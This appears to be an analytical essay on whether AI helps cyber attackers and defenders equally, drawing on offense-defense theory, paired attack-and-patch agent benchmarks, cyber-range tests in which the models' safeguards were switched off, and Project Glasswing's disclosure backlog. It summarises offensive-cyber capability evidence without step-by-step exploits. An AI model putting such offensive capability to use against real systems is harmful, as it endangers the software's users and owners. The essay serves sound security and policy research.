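# Do beneficial and harmful uses of AI grow in step? Evidence from cybersecurity, biology, fraud and persuasion

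## The symmetry assumption and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology, meaning people can use the same system to protect or to harm. A model that finds a bug in a program may help the developer fix it or help an attacker break in. A model that writes persuasive letters can write them for a charity or a swindler. Misuse researchers, companies that release models and governments that regulate them all have to guess how protective and harmful uses will grow as models improve.

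The symmetry assumption is the common guess that a gain in AI capability raises beneficial and harmful uses by matching amounts. People on both sides of the dispute over how freely companies should release their models make this assumption, though few state it explicitly.

The symmetry assumption appears in warnings as "whatever helps defenders helps attackers". Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, describe advanced AI as "generally agnostic to offensive or defensive orientations". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many capabilities that serve cyberattacks can also strengthen defenses. Neither source claims that both sides gain equally. Corsi and colleagues think offensive uses are often easier to build and deploy, and the report leaves open which side benefits more. Other people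 usually add the claim of equal benefit later, when they repeat the point that both sides can use the same capability.

The reassuring version of the symmetry assumption is that good AI will counter bad AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a 2024 interview with the journalist Billy Perrigo, who posted the exchange in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*. Asked about a person who gives an AI the goal of dominating others, LeCun said it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter systems would take down the badly behaved ones, as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one if everyone had the models.

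Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a related argument in a July 2024 letter. According to TIME, he argued that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check. This argument depends on bad actors having similar models but less computing power. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he was more worried about centralization than about any of the specific risks others raise.

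### Four links

For the gains to match, four things have to be equal for protectors and attackers:

1. Shared skill: the ability that helps one side is the ability that helps the other.
2. Uplift: both sides improve by the same amount when they use the model.
3. Conversion: both sides turn the improvement into real results equally well.
4. Access: both sides can get the model, at the same time and on the same terms.

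Beneficial and harmful uses seem most likely to draw on the same skill in software security, because finding a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use, takes much the same work whoever does it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and argues that defenders need AI agents with offensive skills, because tools that only detect flaws are poor at predicting how attacks will go. Once a flaw is found, the attacker writes an exploit, which uses the flaw to break into or damage a system, while the defender writes a patch, which removes the flaw, ideally without breaking anything else. A model could be good at one of these tasks and mediocre at the other. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tests this directly by scoring the same systems on both tasks over the same flaws.

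Uplift is how much better a person or group does a task with AI than with the best tools they had before. Researchers usually measure it with an uplift study, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines as a study in which people attempt a task with and without AI assistance. The result depends heavily on what tools the people without AI may use, since a poorly equipped comparison group inflates the measured uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three kinds of uplift: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack richer or better-defended victims. All three describe attackers, so a test of symmetry also needs matching figures for defenders, who may gain less because they already have good tools, or more because they have the staff to exploit a new one.

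People often confuse uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's performance on a task, with marginal risk, which is the harm the model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. A model could make a would-be thief a far better programmer but add almost no harm if the thief still has no way to collect the money. Marginal risk is also low when attackers can get much the same capability from another model or by another route. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each new release with existing tools, and notes that most evaluations still don't do so systematically.

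Conversion is the step from a capability to a real result, such as an installed fix, a protected population or stolen money. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) collects reasons others have given for expecting attackers to convert more easily than defenders. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders must stop every attack. Fixes cost more and take longer to deploy, especially in places like hospitals. Attackers can rerun an unreliable tool until it works, while defenders must keep their systems available throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality assurance, a constraint attackers don't have.

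The first of these reasons has a decent reply. An attack usually takes several actions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that each one gives the defender a chance to detect it. For example, if an attack took five steps and the defender had an independent one-in-five chance of noticing each, only about a third of attacks would finish unnoticed. So the claims that the attacker needs one success and that the defender needs one success can both be true, of different stages of the same attack.

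Access covers who can use a model, when, and under what restrictions. A company can publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall. It can offer vetted access, giving a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Or it can open a defender-first window, when selected defenders can use the model before everyone else. Vetted access and defender-first windows deliberately make access unequal, and they lose much of their value once attackers have a substitute. Neglect can also make access unequal. Corsi and colleagues mention communities with poor internet connections or little technical knowledge, which may be unable to use AI to protect themselves.

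The symmetry assumption fails if any one link fails, unless another failure offsets it, and an exact offset would be luck. Suppose defenders need sixty days longer than attackers to use what a model finds. A sixty-day head start for defenders would cancel the delay, but if a rival released an open-weight model on day ten, they would lose most of that head start.

### When both sides grow equally

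Even if all four links hold, the two sides' gains don't necessarily cancel out and leave everything unchanged.

The offense-defense balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it. The idea comes from the study of war, and the balance is defined only for a particular conflict and aim. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* gives a hypothetical case in which seizing half of a country costs the attacker three times what defense costs, while seizing all of it costs no more than the defense, because the defenders are too few to cover the whole territory. Cybersecurity has no single balance either. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) identifies forty-four separate expected effects of AI and does not combine them into one answer.

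Older definitions treated the offense-defense balance in a given conflict as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, instead ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment on both sides first favors offense and then defense, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

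A border wall shows why. An attacker can walk around the end of half a wall, so it is worth much less than half as much as a complete one. When both sides are weak, giving both more resources mostly helps the attacker exploit gaps, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. Once the defender can cover nearly everything, few gaps are left to exploit, which they call defensive saturation. Their historical example is the Maginot Line. These French fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany invaded across that border in 1940. Cost was one reason the line stopped short, so Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

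### A simplified example: 100 flaws

The same logic fits in a few lines of arithmetic. Take a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search it independently, and each side finds a share x of the flaws, at random. Attackers then know 100x flaws, and defenders have missed a share 1 − x of those. The flaws that attackers know and defenders have missed therefore number

100x(1 − x).

Attackers have 9 usable flaws when each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25 when each finds half, and 9 again when each finds nine tenths. Their stock nearly triples before it shrinks, even though both sides have the same skill and tools throughout. Someone who looked only at the first half of the curve would conclude that AI favors attackers, while someone who looked only at the second half would conclude that it favors defenders.

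So far the example treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. Let defenders fix only a share r of what they find. They now close a share rx of all flaws, and the flaws that attackers know and can still use number

100x(1 − rx).

The slope of this curve is 100(1 − 2rx), so the count stops rising at x = 1/(2r), which is below 1 only if r exceeds one half. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, better discovery on both sides keeps helping attackers until x reaches 1.

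| Share each side finds (x) | All fixed (r = 1) | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 | 65.7 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

In the column for r = 0.8, the turn toward defense comes at x = 0.625. But even when both sides find every flaw, 20 remain open, up from 9.2 when each side found a tenth. To end up better off than they started, defenders must fix more than 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the flaws they find.

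Only data can show how high r is in practice. Shostack + Friends' *Vulnerability Finding* highlights 1,006 flaws still awaiting a patch in the early results of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's bug-finding program. The value of r surely also differs between kinds of software. If defenders can find flaws in old systems but can't reliably patch them, attackers will concentrate on those systems, as *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts.

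Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has no repair share and, in terms of the four links, assumes perfect conversion. It counts zero days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers know about and the software's developers and users don't, so a flaw stops counting as soon as a defender finds it. With 100 flaws and equal effort, their formula reduces to 100x(1 − x), the case r = 1. They also list four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling. Two are gap exploitation and defensive saturation. The third is that an attack succeeds overall only if it succeeds somewhere. The fourth, local defense superiority, is that attackers gain roughly nothing at a point the defender fully covers. A repair share well below 1 breaks this fourth condition when "coverage" means discovery.

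Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves give a counterexample, a warship that defends itself with interceptor missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and one in five interceptors misses, then 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Scaling up both sides therefore only increases the number of hits on the ship. To reach saturation, the ship would need a virtual wall of interceptors, and they doubt that it could fire so many without the interceptors getting in each other's way.

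Their cyber model makes three more simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. The first matters a lot for AI, because two sides that use similar models may well find similar flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect such overlap to favor the defender, and in the model it does. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, a defender who fixes them all leaves the attacker none, whatever the value of x. But if the defender fixes only a share r of them, the attacker is left with 100x(1 − r) flaws, a number that rises linearly as both sides improve.

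*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) draws on more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and estimates that more than one party independently found 12.7% of them, above earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. In the simple example, the chance that the other side has also found a given flaw equals x, so this figure would put x near 0.13, far to the left of the peak. If discoveries overlap by more than chance, x was even lower. These data predate AI bug-finding. Timothée Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, thinks the field is now moving from sparse to dense sampling of flaws, which would move it toward the defenders' end of the curve. He expects a bumpy 2026 and 2027 on the way because patches roll out slowly.

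The example also leaves out time. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat open vulnerabilities as a queue, in which each one waits until a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. They multiply the rates of arrival, patching and exploitation by the same AI factor. If those rates were constant, each vulnerability would be as likely as before to be exploited before it was patched, but more would arrive each month, so there would be more successful attacks. But a longer backlog also spreads the same patching capacity over more vulnerabilities and gives attackers more targets. Yun and colleagues find that successful exploits can rise more than in proportion to the common speed-up. A later model, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), also lets the number of attackers working on each unpatched flaw grow. In that model, the expected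 total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so a defender gains little by speeding up only one of them.

### Software as a guide to other fields

Most of this theory concerns software, and so does much of the folk wisdom about openness. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how people came to apply that wisdom to AI. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, over fears of misuse. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build it anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe list factors that affect whether such arguments hold.

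Two factors matter on the attackers' side. The first is whether they would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. The second is whether they can absorb and apply it, which depends on whether they read research, whether the publication contains everything they need, and whether defensive knowledge (such as the design of a detector) helps them evade the defense. Together these factors produce what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", in which publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to have found it.

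They reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should instead ask what decision would be right for the whole field.

The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three others: how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The last two account for most of the differences between fields. A software patch often takes weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users by automatic update. For some viruses, such as HIV, every attempt to develop a vaccine has failed. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Publishing nuclear engineering in the 1960s would have been worse, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

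Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which may be harder to change than locks. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detection software could help in principle, but it might require surveillance of calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does.

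Their account of software was a little optimistic. It describes a case in which somebody writes a patch and users receive it, and the repair share r measures how often that happens. Still, if conversion is a problem in software, where fixes are cheapest and fastest, there is little reason to expect it to go better where the fix is a vaccine or a change in how people trust one another.

### The argument from history

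These theories all predict that the balance should shift as technology improves. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds very little movement in the historical record. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per capita fluctuated widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even as warfare moved from swords to airstrikes. His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. Hackers need good security of their own and invaders must hold what they take, so a technology that favors attack or defense doesn't clearly favor one party. He says the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to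 be different.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) is a four-part reply. O'Keefe mainly worries about an AI system turning against humanity, but much of the argument also applies to human attackers.

He first argues that deaths in war do not measure the offense-defense balance, because a period that favors defense can be very deadly if its wars drag on, as the First World War did. Second, a temporary advantage may be enough for an invader to wipe out a people, and a later return to equilibrium would not help them. Third, some attackers have nothing to defend. For example, an AI that doesn't need breathable air has no reason to fear a weapon that poisons the air. Finally, the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide, but conflicts that deadly happened several times a century afterwards.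 This last point is the weakest of the four. A commenter answered that wars may have come to involve more of the planet at once without becoming more destructive for the countries in them.

Wei Dai raised a human version of O'Keefe's third point in a comment on Tabarrok's original post. A lone person who wants to cause mass death with a pathogen is not also a defender, so Tabarrok's explanation for stability doesn't cover the case his post opens with. The biological record is also thin evidence because few people have ever attempted such an attack, so we can't infer much from a long run without disasters about what the next capable person will do.

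Tabarrok's cybersecurity figures can also be read differently. He reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, nearly a fivefold increase overall and roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the internet's share in it. Stable losses alongside rising spending are compatible with attacks becoming easier and defenders spending more to keep up. Tabarrok more or less accepts this in a later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*. He argues that if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies won't lose all their carriers, because they will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the carriers do. The price of the cheapest adequate countermeasure therefore limits the harm from a new weapon.

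That is a good argument about the eventual balance, and it explains why forecasts that assume defenders won't adapt tend to be too pessimistic. But the argument assumes that a defence exists, that the people at risk can afford it, and that they have time to put it in place. One reply to the essay makes the last condition explicit, arguing that the balance should hold when it shifts slowly compared with how fast the parties adapt, and break when it shifts quickly.

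A commenter on the 2023 post, finm, had already suggested how speed alone could give attackers the advantage, while doubting that it will. Suppose an attack takes 40 days of technical work, and a fix takes 10 days of technical work plus 20 days of human testing and approval that AI can't shorten. The defender finishes 10 days ahead. If AI doubles the speed of technical work on both sides, the attack takes 20 days and the fix takes 25, so the attacker finishes 5 days ahead.

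## Tests that set AI agents to attack and defend the same software

The day counts in finm's example are hypothetical. To measure anything like them, researchers have to test the same models on both attack and defense, using the same software and rules, and a few groups have now done so. They test agents, which are AI models with tools that let them carry out a long task by themselves. Because the tests take place in a laboratory, where nobody has to install a patch or collect stolen money, they provide evidence about shared skill and uplift but almost none about conversion or access.

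### Live contests

*Cybersecurity AI*, which collected the arguments for an attacker advantage, also tested them in 23 live contests between AI agents on Hack The Box, a platform where people practice hacking. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, so the contests gave 46 results for each role.

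The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent got any foothold on the rival machine, and 28% of attacks succeeded. Under the loosest definition of defense, which only required the agent to patch at least one vulnerability, 54% of defenders succeeded. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.019).

The gap disappeared when defenders also had to keep the machine's services up for the whole contest. Only 24% both fixed the flaw and kept the services up, and only 15% did so while also keeping every attacker out. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as the remote login configuration, and lost points for downtime.

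The researchers describe these stricter results as near-parity, but 46 results per side are too few to show that. Under the middle definition, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Under the strictest definition, attackers led by 13 points, a gap that a larger study might well have found statistically significant.

The strictest definition is also odd because it requires a patch. In four contests, both teams count as failed defenders even though neither defender found a flaw, neither attacker got in and both machines ran without interruption. The last two rows of this table come from recounting the match-by-match results without requiring a patch.

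| What counts as success | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: any foothold | 13 | 28% |
| Attack: full control of the machine | 1 | 2% |
| Defense: patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Defense: patched, and services stayed up | 11 | 24% |
| Defense: patched, services stayed up, nobody got in | 7 | 15% |
| Defense: services stayed up and nobody got in | 18 | 39% |
| Defense: nobody got in | 33 | 72% |

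Someone could argue for an attacker advantage by comparing 28% with 15%, or for a defender advantage by comparing 2% with 72%. The owner of a machine presumably cares most about the 39% row, but 11 of its 18 cases reflect the attacking agent's incompetence rather than successful defence, because the defending agent had patched nothing.

The rules helped defenders in other ways too. Defenders started with an administrator login to their own machine, while attackers got only a network address. Fifteen minutes is also short for an attack with several stages. The researchers sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the contests did not measure fully autonomous performance by either side.

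### Known flaws with prices attached

Hack The Box doesn't publish a list of the flaws on each machine, so the contests don't show whether an attacker missed a flaw or found it and failed to use it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by starting from 40 known flaws in 25 real software systems. Each flaw had earned the person who reported it a reward, called a bug bounty, of between $10 and $30,485.

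Agents had three attempts at each of three tasks. In Detect, the agent had to find a flaw in the system without being told where to look. In Exploit, it received a description of one flaw and had to write a working exploit. In Patch, it received the description and had to repair the code.

Zhang and colleagues ran two of the models both in their makers' coding products and with a plain command line. The choice of tools affected the results more than the choice of model.

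| Model and tools | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 in Codex CLI | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI's o3, plain command line | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking mode), plain command line | 67.5% | 60% |

Defense leads by 30 points or more with the coding products, and attack leads slightly without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with repairs but do little for exploits. Refusals may have widened the gap for Codex CLI with o3, which refused 14% of the time. They can't be the main cause, since Claude Code never refused and its gap is nearly as wide. Much of the defender's advantage here therefore comes from products built for programmers, and a determined attacker could build equally good tools for attacking.

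The grading also favored defenders. A patch passed if it blocked one particular exploit and the software still worked, but a real attacker would then try another.

The dollar values compare only two kinds of defensive work, Detect and Patch. The researchers put no price on Exploit because the damage from an attack is hard to estimate. The best agent on Detect earned $3,720, and the best on Patch earned $14,422. All eight agents together earned $9,700 on Detect and $69,508 on Patch, counting a bounty again for each agent that won it. These figures show that the bottleneck in 2025 was finding flaws, a step that attackers and defenders share. The best agent found a flaw in only 12.5% of Detect tasks. A year later, the bottleneck in Project Glasswing was fixing flaws, because AI found them faster than people fixed them.

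### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of finding and patching vulnerabilities, the AI Cyber Challenge, had no attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that find and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. For the final in August 2025, the organizers hid 70 artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA staff report that the teams found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch.

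Published percentages for the same result differ. DARPA's announcement gives 86% found and 68% patched, while DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% and 61%. The lower figures are percentages of the 70 hidden flaws. The higher ones would fit a total of 63, which is the number of challenges given in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest. The announcement describes its 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 patched out of 54 found is 80%.

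That 80% is the competition's closest equivalent to the repair share r in the 100-flaw example, where defenders had to fix about 91% of the flaws they found to end up better off. It is also a generous estimate, because no maintainer had to review or accept the patches. The teams did worse on flaws that nobody had planted. They found 18 of these, 12 in Java and six in C, and supplied 11 patches, all for Java.

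The widely quoted cost of $152 per task can also mislead, because a successful task could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw exists or an assessment of a bug report. Total spending was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each distinct planted flaw that somebody patched. The two figures differ partly because seven finalists worked on the same challenges and could each score for the same flaw.

By DARPA's count, the share of flaws found rose from 37% in the August 2024 semifinal to 86% in the final a year later, and the share patched rose from 25% to 68%. Defensive capability evidently grew fast, but the competition didn't score attacks, so its results can't show whether defense grew as fast as offense. The finalists continued their work afterwards, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities in real software by March 2026.

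### Repeats with newer models

All the models in those tests are now out of date. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, from October 2026, repeats the paired design with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol. It also uses five software environments whose flaws had no public solution, because a model might otherwise remember a published exploit or fix.

Repair scored higher than attack in two of the five environments and lower in three. Attack scored 0.16 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but results differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. The open-weight model Qwen3.8 Max scored 0.53 for attack and zero for repair. Repair scored higher than attack in two separate sets of cryptographic tasks. Attack and repair tasks earn partial credit by different criteria, so Claude Opus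 5's scores don't mean that it is nearly three times better at attacking than at repairing.

The researchers also tested whether a repair holds up against a second attack, which *BountyBench* could not check. They looked at 524 moments in the defenders' work when the original exploit had stopped working, and in 92 of them (18%) a different exploit still succeeded. Some of these moments came before a repair was finished, so 18% isn't a failure rate for finished patches. Testing only the original exploit, however, would have missed all 92 cases.

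### A network with nobody defending it

Many tests of AI hacking measure only the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and sets models to break into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models beat Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

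*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at $429 and 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Three conditions made the attack easier. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The safeguards affect who can use this capability. The perfect record is hard to interpret because these runs don't show how often the models would have succeeded without the head start.

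The absence of defenders matters most for the symmetry assumption. A test like this can show that attackers are improving against a fixed target, and the jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 is strong evidence that they are. It can also estimate what an attack costs. It can't show whether defenders improved by the same amount, or whether a defender using the same model would have noticed the attack during those 15 hours.

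The time limit also affects the results, because every one of these runs would have counted as a failed attack under the 15-minute limit of the 2025 contests.

*ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. The best agent solved 157 tasks with standard defenses switched off. Switching on even these passive defenses cut success rates substantially, though not to zero. The AI Security Institute acknowledged earlier in 2026 that its cyber ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, partly because agents may soon beat every range without them.

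Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On a simulated military network, the attacker captured all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a simulated business network, the defender only slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%.

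*Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), found an even sharper split in 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders. Attackers broke into the business network in all 10 attempts, but never beat the defenders of the military network in 10 attempts. This was true for both of the models used as defenders. The attacking model was the same throughout, so the outcome seems to have depended on the network. Time may also have mattered, since each session lasted about six hours and an attacker in the group's earlier work had needed about 48 hours to take over an undefended military-grade range. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before the sessions ended.

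Both studies come largely from Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools and also led the 2025 contest study. Its researchers have an interest in showing that AI defenders work, though the defenders did not do well in the business network test.

### Shared skill and equal uplift

Attackers and defenders both need to be able to find weaknesses in software. For $168 a run, a company could use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to attack its own network and find the weaknesses there. In a similar exercise, AI Security Institute staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

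Once a flaw is found, an AI agent can be better at exploiting it than at repairing it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 memory flaws of one type but repaired only 11. An agent can also defend better than it attacks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested alias2-mini, a small model made by Alias Robotics. It captured nothing when it attacked one set of test networks, but it defended them as well as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did. On the harder business network, it locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as were lost with no defender. Routine hardening apparently takes little attacking skill, while defending against an active intruder takes skills closer to an attacker's.

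Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless claim that gains in attack capability "are matched by equivalent gains on the defense side", because both agents use the same improving models. This is almost exactly the symmetry assumption, but their experiments don't test it. Testing it would require running successive generations of a model in both roles and comparing the gains.

The October 2026 study comes closer. It gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and the later GPT-5.5, the same tools and the same 209 published memory flaws. Successful attacks rose from 161 to 201, while successful repairs rose only from 175 to 178, so a small and statistically uncertain lead for repair became an 11-percentage-point lead for attack. Repair's higher starting point doesn't explain the difference, because attack gained 40 of a possible 48 successes and repair gained only 3 of a possible 34.

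This comparison covers only one pair of models and one family of flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex may have been unusually good at repairs for its age because it specializes in coding. The comparison is still the most direct evidence here on whether attackers and defenders gain equally from a better model, and in this case their gains were unequal.

Even that comparison measures what agents can do alone. None of these experiments compared people working with a model to people working without one, as an uplift study would.

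## Project Glasswing: AI found flaws faster than people fixed them

After an AI model finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm it, tell the people responsible for the code, and repair it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides public data on each of these steps. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough. It aimed to secure important software before other developers built models with similar skills.

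The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported an expansion in June. In October Anthropic merged the program into a three-tier access system (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

The program had two parts. In the first, partners searched their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update from May 22, reports that in about a month they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. In the second part, Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which often depend on volunteers. Outsiders can follow only this second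 part closely, because Anthropic publishes a running count of the open-source flaws but only totals and examples for the partners.

### From candidate to patch

One of the open-source flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview showed that an attacker could use the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

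A finding like this starts as a candidate, a possible flaw that a model has flagged. Usually one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The report goes privately to the project's maintainers, the people who look after the code. If they agree with it, they write, test and release a patch. The wolfSSL flaw had been patched, but most candidates had not.

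| Stage | High or critical flaws, May 22 | All flaws, May 22 | All flaws, November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The first column comes from Anthropic's May update. For flaws of all severities, the May figures for checking and confirmation come from SecurityWeek, and those for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November column comes from the dashboard itself, last updated on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

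By May, reviewers had confirmed that 90.6% of the more serious candidates they checked were real flaws, a low rate of false alarms. However, they agreed with the model's high or critical severity rating in only 62.4% of cases.

The rows don't follow a single shrinking group of flaws, because some maintainers asked for the model's findings without waiting for a human check. Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unchecked reports by May 22. Meanwhile, it had not yet reported another 827 serious flaws that people had confirmed, so the first delay was at Anthropic, before maintainers had seen the flaws.

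By November, the maintainers' backlog had tripled from about 1,500 reported but unpatched flaws to about 4,500, even though the share of reported flaws that were patched had doubled from 6% to 12%. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number patched by about 23 a week. Maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports.

Twelve percent is far below the roughly 91% that defenders needed in the 100-flaw example. But it is a snapshot, and maintainers will eventually repair some of the remaining flaws.

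Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers had before publication. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. And its reports were adding work for maintainers who already had too much to do.

The first reason no longer applies, because every report from May had passed the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches counted by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, they would have covered only 39%. Anthropic has since removed some duplicate reports, so the maximum may be somewhat higher. The two-week average repair time that Anthropic gave for serious flaws is also less reassuring than it looks, because it presumably includes only repaired flaws.

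### Two counts of the same fixes

News reports in November gave two very different numbers of fixes, though both numbers came from Anthropic and described the position on November 2. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has tracked the program since April. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws in 680 projects.

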